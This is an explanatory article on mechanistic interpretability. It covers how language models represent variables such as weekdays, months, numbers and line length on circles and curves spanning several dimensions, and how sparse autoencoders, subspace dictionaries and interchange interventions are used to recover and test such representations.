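# Recovering multidimensional variables as single units: subspace dictionaries and learned subspace interventions

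## Variables that need more than one direction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a list of numbers called an activation, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, is largely about working out how activations represent particular variables, such as which weekday a sentence mentions, how old a person is, or how many characters the current line already has.

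Many quantities can be represented well by a single direction in activation space, which is the usual working assumption. Others lie along circles or curves that span more than one direction, and a method that looks for single directions tends to split such a variable into several parts.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

The activation is a column $h$ of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $v$ of length one in that space. Reading along $v$ means taking the inner product $v^\top h$, which is a single number, and writing along $v$ means adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$, which gives $h + \alpha v$.

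A subspace does the same job with several directions at once. Take $k$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. The coordinates of $h$ in the subspace are the $k$ numbers $V^\top h$, and the projection of $h$, the nearest point to it in the subspace, is

$$Ph = VV^\top h.$$

The remainder $h - Ph$ is perpendicular to the subspace. Rotating the columns of $V$ among themselves changes the coordinates but leaves $P$ unchanged, so a plane has no preferred pair of axes. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted by a fixed offset $b$, and it consists of all points $b + Vy$.

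### Superposition and the standard sparse autoencoder

In their survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the one-direction-per-feature picture as a sum,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i,$$

where a feature is some property of the input, $f_i$ is its strength (zero when it is absent) and $w_i$ is its direction. Superposition is the case where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, $n > d$. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and a reading along one of them picks up the others. For unit-length directions,

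$$w_i^\top h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \, w_i^\top w_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference. Shi and colleagues give a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only feature 1 is on, with strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is exact. If all three features are on with equal strength, they sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one, so superposition is useful only while features are sparse.

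A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition without labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(Eh + b_e), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_d = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j D_j.$$

The encoder matrix $E$ and bias $b_e$ turn the activation into $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ far larger than $d$. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the unit-length columns $D_j$ and an offset $b_d$. One latent is the pair of a scalar activity $z_j$ and its direction $D_j$. In the simplest version $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

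$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so every unit of activity costs something and most latents stay at zero. Later designs change the sparsity rule. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each input and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold, below which it stays silent, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

In all of these, each latent contributes a multiple of one direction. With ReLU or JumpReLU the multiple is never negative, so a single latent can only represent points on a ray from the origin.

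### The week on a circle

The days of the week can be placed on a unit circle, with day $j$ at angle $2\pi j/7$, where $j$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Each day then has two coordinates, a cosine along the axis through Monday and a sine along the perpendicular axis.

| Day | Axis through Monday | Perpendicular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
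| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate on the axis through Monday, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The perpendicular axis gives all seven days different coordinates, but in the wrong order: from top to bottom, they run Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. On a continuous circle, two different points share each coordinate on any axis, except at the axis's two extremes.

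Writing to a single direction also fails. Moving one day forward is a rotation by $2\pi/7$, so the new Monday-axis coordinate is $\cos(2\pi/7)$ times the old one minus $\sin(2\pi/7)$ times the other coordinate. A fixed step along one direction can't do this because the change depends on the starting day. Moving from Monday to Tuesday lowers the Monday-axis coordinate by 0.38, while moving from Saturday to Sunday raises it by 0.85.

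*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. The paper found the circle using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side, which suggests that the circle represents a range of times and not only the seven days.

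The shape seems to come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the gap between them, wherever in the year they fall. For simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrence counts, they prove that this symmetry forces the vectors into pairs of waves, $a_n\cos(k_n x)$ and $a_n\sin(k_n x)$, where $x$ is the position in the year and the amplitudes $a_n$ shrink as the frequency $k_n$ grows. The lowest-frequency pair traces the circle. The theory covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes closely match those in large language models. The circle still appeared when they deleted every co-occurrence between months from the counts, because words like "ski" and "beach"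 also carry information about the season.

### Ordered variables that do not wrap around

Age, temperature and calendar year don't loop back to their starting point, so a single direction has a better chance of representing them. It can often put their values in the right order, but it gets the spacing between them wrong.

Suppose five equally spaced ages lie on a half-circle, at 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. Projected onto the diameter, they fall at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. The order is preserved, but the outer gaps are 0.29 and the inner ones 0.71, so the projection is least sensitive at the ends of the range. Years show a similar pattern. In the formula of Karkada and colleagues for a sequence with ends, the leading component is a sine wave $\sin(k_1 x)$, with $x$ running from −1 to 1 and $k_1$ between $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. The value along that component flattens towards both ends of the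 period and then reverses.

Further components oscillate faster, and a linear probe (a linear regression from the activation to the variable) can combine them to make its output more nearly linear in the variable. The theory predicts that the squared error falls roughly as $1/r$ when the probe can use $r$ components, and year embeddings trained on Wikipedia match this prediction. The probe's weights are still one direction, but the years lie on a curve rather than along that direction. Projecting the curve onto the direction gives a useful estimate of the year, but moving an activation along the direction takes it off the curve.

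### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

Two different counts are in play here, and the literature uses "dimension" for both. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, separate them by writing a manifold, here a smooth low-dimensional shape, as

$$h(\theta) = b + V\gamma(\theta).$$

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates in $\theta$, which together specify a position on the shape. The span dimension is the number of columns $V$ needs for its span to contain the shape after the offset $b$ is subtracted.

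A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 2. A helix, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, c\,\theta)$, also has intrinsic dimension 1 but spans 3 dimensions. The curve $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$ goes around once in one plane and twice in another, so it spans 4. Variables can also lie on surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B represents colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as the other coordinate. Two numbers specify a colour, but the bowl spans 3 dimensions.

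Months roughly follow the four-dimensional curve. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, built month vectors from co-occurrence counts in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. In the first plane, consecutive months were a median of 31 degrees apart, close to the ideal 30. In a second plane, they went round twice as fast, with a median of 66 degrees against an ideal of 60. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels. In three dimensions, the loop looks like a saddle. Weekdays can also have extra directions. In GPT-2, the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found occupies the second and third principal components, while the first is an overall intensity that sets the radius, so the full structure is closer to a cone. A method that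 fixes the dimension at two in advance may therefore miss part of the variable.

**The number helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B hold the whole numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number $a$ as a matrix $C$ applied to a list of functions of $a$:

$$B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right).$$

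With one period, the curve is an ordinary helix. The paper uses four periods, $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$, so that the period-10 circle tracks the last digit and the period-2 part tracks whether the number is odd or even. This gives nine functions: $a$ itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each period. The period-2 sine is zero for every whole number, so the span dimension is at most eight. The intrinsic dimension is one, since $a$ alone fixes the position.

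To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted the fitted activation for the right one, and measured how much the raw score of the correct answer rose. On addition, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the whole original activation, 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial in $a$. But the helix did worse than the principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so number activations probably contain further structure that the helix does not capture.

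A model writing text of fixed width has to track how many characters are already on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by re-wrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 mean vectors form a twisting curve with intrinsic dimension 1, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance. The span dimension is therefore about six, though this estimate, like any from real activations, depends on the variance cut-off.

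A linear probe on the same model predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding that the count is stored along a line. They explain the bending as a trade-off. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up far too many dimensions, while a single direction would leave nearby counts too hard to tell apart. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and distant counts distinct. The six dimensions also affect behaviour, since replacing only that part of the activation with the average for another count changed where the model inserted a line break.

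### When a feature is irreducible

Any two scalars make a point in a plane, so a plane alone is no proof of a two-dimensional variable. Engels and colleagues offer a definition that separates the cases. Take a feature $f$ with several coordinates and consider its distribution over the inputs on which it is active. Rotate and shift the coordinates in any way you like, and split them into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some rotation, shift and split makes one of these true:

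- $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$: the groups are statistically independent, and the feature is *separable*.
- $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$ with $0 < w < 1$, where $\delta(b)$ puts all its weight on $b = 0$ and the two terms never overlap: the feature is a *mixture* of parts that never occur together, one of them of lower dimension.

If nothing achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

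Points spread evenly around a continuous unit circle are irreducible. Their coordinates $a$ and $b$ are dependent, since $a = 0.6$ forces $b$ to be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotation can't remove this dependence because it leaves the circle unchanged. The distribution is also not a mixture, which would require a straight line containing a positive share of the points. A line meets a circle at two points at most, and these have probability zero.

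The joint distribution of two unrelated scalars, such as the length of the current line and the age of the person under discussion, factorises without any rotation, so the plane splits into two one-dimensional features. Correlated scalars can still be reducible. A tilted Gaussian cloud has correlated coordinates, but rotating the axes to line up with the cloud makes them independent. Dog breed with a separate axis for each breed is an example of a mixture, since a poodle is at zero on every axis but its own.

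Under the strict definition, the week is a mixture, because its seven points are isolated rather than a continuous circle, and the line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two sevenths of them if the days are equally common. To handle real data, Engels and colleagues relax the definition into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, in bits, and higher values favour irreducibility. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around some line, and lower values favour irreducibility. GPT-2's weekdays scored 0.95 bits and 0.475, between a synthetic feature built to be irreducible (2.68 and 0.18) and a reducible one (0.37 and 0.64). The weekdays scored as more irreducible than typical groups of latents in GPT-2, but much less so than the synthetic irreducible feature.

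*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a rival account of such circles. It treats each month as its own one-dimensional feature and attributes the circle to correlation. Features that tend to occur with their neighbours can share a few dimensions, and the interference among them then helps reconstruction. In support, the paper shows that a decoder without a ReLU still recovers the individual months. Shi and colleagues regard the question as open. The in-between times in Mistral count somewhat against separate features, as do the experiments in which Engels and colleagues moved activations around the circle and changed the model's answers, but neither rules them out. Under either account, the values lie around a loop, and a single direction still does not separate Tuesday from Sunday.

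Allowing irreducible features turns the sum of directions into a sum of subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

$$h = \sum_{i} V_i y_i + \xi,$$

where $V_i$ holds the directions of feature $i$, $y_i$ its coordinates, $\xi$ is noise, and only a few of the $y_i$ are nonzero on any input. If every $V_i$ has a single column, the earlier formula returns.

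Recovering a variable as one unit means finding its subspace $V_i$. If inputs can be labeled with the variable's value, the subspace can be learned from those labels, as distributed alignment search does by gradient descent on swaps between inputs. Without labels, one can train a dictionary whose units are subspaces, using block sparsity, which limits how many groups of directions can be active at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that when this limit depends only on the overall size of each group's activity, training selects subspaces but does not determine the axes inside them.

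## How to test whether one unit holds the whole variable

A fitted subspace or dictionary block may hold only part of a variable such as the weekday, with the rest elsewhere in the activation, or it may hold the variable mixed with other things. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls the two desired properties completeness and exclusivity. A complete representation contains all the information about the concept, and an exclusive one contains no information about anything else. These properties resemble recall and precision in search, and it is easy to get either without the other. The full activation at a position is complete for every variable present there but exclusive for none. A latent that fires only on Monday is exclusive but misses six of the seven days.

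Five tests, roughly from cheapest to most demanding, catch these failures:

1. The same unit is active for every value of the variable.
2. Its code (the coordinates inside the unit) tells the values apart and keeps their order or cycle.
3. Swapping the unit between two inputs changes the model's answer to the one that the source's value implies.
4. Other variables keep their values during the swap.
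5. All this holds for values and prompts that played no part in the fitting.

Activity and codes can be checked on recorded activations. Swaps require extra runs of the model, but only swaps can show whether the unit affects the model's behaviour.

### Activity for every value

Bhalla and colleagues give this test a formal version for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary captures a manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one small set $S^*$ of latents such that

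$$\Big\lVert h(\theta) - \sum_{j \in S^*} z_j D_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The set has to be the same for all values. In a block dictionary, it should be a single block.

A good reconstruction score does not show that one unit holds the whole variable. A dictionary with seven latents, each pointing at one day of the week, can reconstruct every day perfectly with one active latent, even though no latent is active for more than one day. Bhalla and colleagues point out that low error means the geometry survives somewhere in the code. It may still be spread across many latents. The score also averages over the whole activation, of which the weekday is a small part, so a dictionary can lose the weekday with little increase in error.

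When the seven days of the week lie on the unit circle, a ReLU latent pointing along the Monday axis is active for Monday, Tuesday and Sunday. It is inactive for the other four days because their coordinates along that axis are negative. For a block that switches on according to the length of its two-coordinate code, that length is 1 for all seven days.

On real text, it helps to check each value separately, because a unit that never fires on Sunday can still fire on 86% of day names if the days are equally common. Dalili and Mahdavi pick the unit that best detects a family of words, then measure absorption, or how much other units represent the family when the main one is weak or inactive. They score the block's whole decoded contribution, so the result does not depend on the choice of axes inside the block.

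A unit should be active when the variable is present and inactive when it is absent, since a unit that is always active meets the first condition trivially. One block in a GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, so it may be a good unit for calendar time, but it is not exclusive to the weekday. A subspace learned from swaps has no active or inactive state, so testing it starts with the codes.

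### Telling the values apart, in order

The simplest check is to train a linear classifier to predict the value from the unit's code and score it on held-out examples. Chance accuracy for weekdays is one in seven. Comparisons between a block and separate latents need the same size limit for both, and Dalili and Mahdavi allow either one block of six directions or up to six separate latents.

To test whether the codes preserve the order of the days, one can average the codes for each day and find the shortest closed route through the seven averages, which should visit the days in calendar order. Classification doesn't test this. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used this test in *Spokes, not a Ring* to confirm that their weekday averages follow the calendar. Seven points have 360 closed routes, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of passing. For ages or years, the equivalent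 test uses the shortest open route.

Context can make a unit that holds the whole variable look as if it doesn't. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts ending in a weekday and found that activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters, because most of it had come from context shifting all seven days together.

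A high probe score is weaker evidence than it looks. Engels and colleagues use a circular probe, which is a linear probe for the cosine and sine of the angle assigned to each day of the week. A linear map plus a constant can send seven points in general position in six or more dimensions to any seven points in a plane, so the probe would fit the seven average activations as well with the days scrambled as in their real order. Engels and colleagues limit the probe to five principal components to reduce overfitting, but that still leaves five weights per coordinate for seven days. Refitting the probe with shuffled day labels shows how much of the score comes from this flexibility.

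A circular PCA plot shows how the averages are laid out, but the model may compute its answer in some other way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The months form a circle at the month's own token. At the last token, though, the model adds 6 and 8 using the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. When they copied this intermediate result into a run on an addition prompt, the model wrote the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never wrote a month. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18.

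### Swapping the unit

The causal test runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. An interchange intervention then replaces the base's activation with

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P$ projects onto the candidate subspace, and lets the model carry on from $h'$. The part inside the subspace now comes from the source and everything perpendicular to it from the base. If the subspace is affine, its offset cancels in the difference. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the same operation as rotating the activation, replacing some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back.

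Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesised variable predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{answer after swap } n = \text{predicted answer } n\,\big].$$

The base and source prompts need different offsets, because with the same offset, swapping the starting day and copying the source's answer would give the same result. For example, the base could be "three days after Monday" and the source "two days after Wednesday". If the swapped subspace holds the starting day, the model should answer Saturday, three days after Wednesday. Thursday would mean that the swap had no effect, Friday that it copied the source's whole answer, and Wednesday that it changed the offset instead of the day.

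Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test at the last token of weekday questions, just before the layer-18 addition. Swapping an eight-dimensional subspace for the starting day gave an IIA of 98.7%. A swap that did nothing would still succeed on about one random pair in seven, because the two questions would share a starting day. The 98.7% result supports completeness, but it doesn't show that the days form a circle, because eight dimensions can hold seven points in any arrangement.

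As an example of a swap, suppose each weekday lies exactly on the unit circle. The base is Monday, at $(1, 0)$, and the source is Wednesday, at $(-0.22, 0.97)$.

| Coordinates swapped | New point | Distance from centre | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.00 | Wednesday |
| First only | (−0.22, 0) | 0.22 | Between Thursday and Friday |
| Second only | (1, 0.97) | 1.39 | Nearest Tuesday |

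Either coordinate alone gives the wrong day, and one of them also leaves the point far inside the circle. Engels and colleagues tested such points by placing Mistral 7B's weekday code at a grid of positions from the centre out to twice the radius, and found that the model's answer followed the angle.

A successful swap between one pair of days does not show that a unit holds the whole variable. Swapping only along the direction from Monday to Wednesday moves Monday exactly onto Wednesday. But with Friday as the source, the same one-dimensional swap takes Monday to $(0.05, 0.76)$, which is nearest Wednesday rather than Friday. The score should therefore average over all 42 ordered pairs of different days.

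**Rotating the axes.** Rotating the axes inside a subspace leaves $P$ unchanged, so every full swap still gives the same $h'$. It also preserves the distances between codes. The one-coordinate results in the table would change, because they depend on where the axes lie. It therefore makes little sense to label the separate coordinates of a weekday block, or to compare two fitted subspaces column by column. Feucht and colleagues compare two subspaces, whose directions are the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$, using the singular values of $V_1^\top V_2$, which don't depend on the choice of axes. The average singular value is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

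Sometimes a particular rotation does matter. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs after its weights rotate them by 20 degrees. The network always gives the correct output, but swapping the value of one hidden neuron gives wrong counterfactual outputs. Rotating the axes back puts one input on each coordinate, and the swaps then give the right outputs. The plane has a preferred pair of axes because it contains two separate variables. For the weekday circle, no rotation yields two variables that can be swapped independently.

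If a swap fails, the subspace may be incomplete, or the model may hold a second copy of the variable elsewhere in the activation, which the swap leaves unchanged. To deal with the second possibility, Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts, then wrote the new day into the plane. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually did better than swapping the top five principal components while leaving the rest alone. The result shows that the plane is enough when the rest of the activation is neutral, but not that it would override a competing copy. A successful swap can also mislead, since it may work through directions that the model does not normally use.

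### Leaving other variables unchanged

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turn completeness and exclusivity into two swap scores. Suppose a subspace is meant to hold a city's continent, and swap it from Tokyo into prompts about Paris. The Cause score is the share of continent questions on which the model now answers "Asia". The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as language, on which it still gives the answer for Paris. Their overall score is the plain average,

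$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Swapping the full activation in Llama 2 7B scored 40.5% on cities, people and other things absent from the fitting data. A swap that changes nothing would score at least 50% by this formula, because its Iso score would be perfect on prompts that the model already answers correctly. The Cause and Iso scores are much more informative when reported separately.

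Cause and Iso also tend to trade off. When Huang and colleagues enlarged each method's feature from about 1% to half of the available dimensions, Cause generally rose and Iso fell. Anyone reporting a high IIA should therefore also report the dimension of the subspace used. A subspace trained only to change a city's continent also changed its time zone in 62% of swaps, so even nearly perfect completeness would not have justified calling it a continent unit.

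Some of this leakage may come from the model rather than the method. Country and language remained hard to separate under all five supervised methods tested, as did latitude and longitude. Entailed attributes need particular care, since moving a city to a country on another continent should also change its continent.

For the weekday, the obvious variable to hold fixed is the offset in the question, and mixing offsets as above tests it automatically. Variables that don't appear in the question need their own prompts. Context shifts the codes of all seven days, so a swap between unrelated sentences also carries some of the source's context into the base, which tests built from a single template won't reveal.

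Appapogu and colleagues test a subspace without paired prompts. They draw random points from the fitted shape, blend them into the model's activation on unrelated instructions, and have another language model grade the resulting text. They measure exclusivity by whether the text is about the target concept, and completeness by the variety of instances across all the samples. An "animals" subspace that produces only mammals scores lower on variety. This method works for concepts with hundreds of members, but it does not check whether another specific variable, such as the month, kept its value.

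### Values and prompts not used in fitting

The 98.7% weekday result comes from 512 held-out pairs, after training on 3,584 others. But there are only 98 weekday prompts, all from one template, and every pair is drawn from the 70 that Llama answered correctly. Each of those prompts therefore appears about a hundred times in training on average. The test pairs are mostly new combinations of familiar prompts, so testing on them guards against memorised pairs but little else.

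Huang and colleagues use two stricter splits. One holds out a quarter of the entities for testing and keeps the templates the same, and the other holds out a quarter of the templates and keeps the entities the same. A subspace can do well on one split and badly on the other, for instance if it encodes the wording of the question as well as the attribute.

Appapogu and colleagues also withhold particular days and years, which is a sharp test for a circular variable. One can fit a plane to Monday through Friday, then project Saturday and Sunday onto it. They will fall in their own places on the circle if the whole week lies in one plane, but at the centre of the other five days if the model gave every day its own perpendicular direction of equal length.

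Points between the days are another kind of unseen value, but they need not mean anything, even when a smooth curve can be drawn through the seven days. The displacement of "very early on Monday" towards Sunday had suggested that the circle also represents the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such displacements in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar ones. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock hours lay outside the weekday plane. The plane is therefore more specific to weekdays than it first seemed.

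### Controls

Every swap or removal disturbs the model, and some disturbances would change the answer wherever they were made. Each control below rules out one such explanation for a changed answer.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal dimension | Swapping any subspace of that size would work |
| Random change, or removed component, of equal norm | Any disturbance of that strength would work |
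| Subspace of another concept, such as months for weekdays | The unit affects related words in general |
| Equal number of top principal components | Directions of high variance are all that matters |
| Shuffled labels | The fitting procedure finds a pattern in anything |
| Random points around the concept's average | Only the centre of the subspace matters, not its directions |

A random subspace matched only in dimension is a weak control, because a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains on average a share $k/d$ of a vector's squared length. For a plane in a 4,096-dimensional activation, that is 0.05%, or about 2% of the length. Swapping the component in such a plane changes almost nothing, so nearly any fitted plane will beat it. A stronger control rescales the random change to the length of $P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$. For a removal, which replaces $h$ with $h - Ph$, the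 control removes a random component of the same length as $Ph$.

Gupta and colleagues used controls of equal norm to test the time-of-day reading. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the weekday code up to halfway towards a neighbouring day moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A random push of the same length, perpendicular to the circle, moved it by less than 0.03 hours. A push of that size along the "late minus early" direction, outside the plane, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, which shows that the model can respond to pushes of that size.

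Comparing a dictionary block with another concept's block is a stricter test than comparing it with a random control, since a weekday block and a month block may both respond to calendar text. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the component in their weekday block's subspace, and the total probability of weekday names fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a different concept's component left the total at 88.9%, and the random control left it at 90.0%. The effect is specific to the weekday block, but the measure sums the probabilities of all seven names, so it doesn't show whether the block determines which day the model names.

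Appapogu and colleagues used the random points around the average, which steered almost as well as the fitted affine subspaces in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model they tested. In such a case, good steering is better evidence of where the subspace is centred than of which directions it contains. Synthetic data allow a more direct check, because the true subspace is known and can be compared with the fitted one.

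## Why dictionaries of single directions split a variable

A standard sparse autoencoder for Mistral 7B has 77 latents that respond selectively to month names. Dalili and Mahdavi recorded which latent contributed most at each point around the ring of months. Twelve latents contributed most at some point, and together they accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activity on month names.

A few directions would span the whole ring, yet training produces many more. Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons for this, one from geometry and one from the sparsity penalty.

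### Too few directions active at once

Suppose a feature spans $q$ dimensions and its activations have length $t$. A dictionary has $N$ directions for it, of which at most $k$ can be active on any one input, and it must reconstruct every value of the feature to within an error $\varepsilon$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if $k < q$, then for small enough $\varepsilon$

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k},$$

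where $C$ does not depend on the error. If $k$ reaches $q$, the problem disappears, because $q$ perpendicular directions reconstruct everything exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{q-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the active directions, and the resulting bands must together cover the feature. So $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{q-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

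For a circle with one active direction, $q = 2$, $k = 1$ and the exponent is 1. If coefficients can be positive or negative, each direction covers a whole line through the centre. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, the worst-placed point is at an angle of $\pi/(2N)$ from the nearest line, which gives an error of $\sin(\pi/(2N))$ on a unit circle. Keeping the error below 5% takes 32 directions, and below 1% takes 158. With ReLU latents, the counts are about twice as high (63 and 315) because each latent covers only a ray. Two perpendicular signed directions used together reconstruct every point exactly.

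In higher dimensions, the bound grows faster as the error shrinks. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active latent, doubles it with three, and raises it by 15% with five.

The theorem also assumes that the feature fills some patch of the sphere in its subspace. A continuous circle meets this condition, since any arc is enough. Seven isolated weekdays do not, and seven directions reconstruct them perfectly. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also fails the condition. Covering such a curve one latent at a time takes a number of directions that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^5$. The steepest exponents therefore apply only to features that vary freely in all their dimensions.

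Noise and other active features add to the error in the formula, but the bound still holds as long as the total error stays small.

Dalili and Mahdavi used synthetic activations to test how often a trained dictionary has too few latents for a feature. Each activation was the sum of four features from a set of 256, and each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK dictionaries with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of the activity in each feature's subspace.

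| Active latents per input | 4-dimensional features | 16-dimensional features | Variance explained, 16-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.1 latents | 31.8 latents | 92.6% |
| 32 | 8.0 latents | 646.8 latents | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, the counts are about twice the dimension, consistent with one latent for each end of every axis. With 32, each active feature gets an average of eight latents, which is more than enough for four dimensions but only half of what 16 dimensions need. The large features then fragment and lose much of their reconstruction quality.

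Weekdays and months span far fewer dimensions than this. The Mistral dictionary with the twelve month latents activates an average of 285 latents per token, so a shortage of active latents is unlikely to be the main reason it splits the months.

### The penalty on using two directions

That dictionary was trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. If the dictionary's directions are the two axes, the point $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ on the unit circle has a code of 0.71 and 0.71, and the penalty is 1.41. With an extra direction along the diagonal, the point can be coded as a single 1, and the penalty is 1. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly, so training favors the second because its penalty is lower.

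The two-axis code has a penalty of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, over the whole circle. With enough directions spread around the circle, the penalty is close to 1 at every point. Adding these directions can thus reduce the average penalty by about a fifth without improving the reconstruction.

Dalili and Mahdavi turn this into a theorem for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace. They write the loss as $\tfrac12\lVert h - Da\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$, where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, and give every input the code $a$ that minimises it. If the dictionary is a perpendicular basis, the best code shrinks each large coordinate by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along each axis. A new unit direction with coordinates $c$ can then remove some of that error. On inputs whose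 signs match those of $c$, its inner product with the error is

$$\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

Switching the new direction on lowers the loss whenever this exceeds $\lambda$, which it always does because $\lVert c\rVert_1 > 1$ for any unit vector that does not lie along an axis. For the diagonal it is $1.41\lambda$. If $\lambda < t/\sqrt q$, adding any such direction therefore strictly lowers the average loss, even though the basis already spans the subspace.

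Suppose a dictionary has a fixed size and its spare latents are all copies of the basis directions. Turning one copy slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so this dictionary is not a local minimum.

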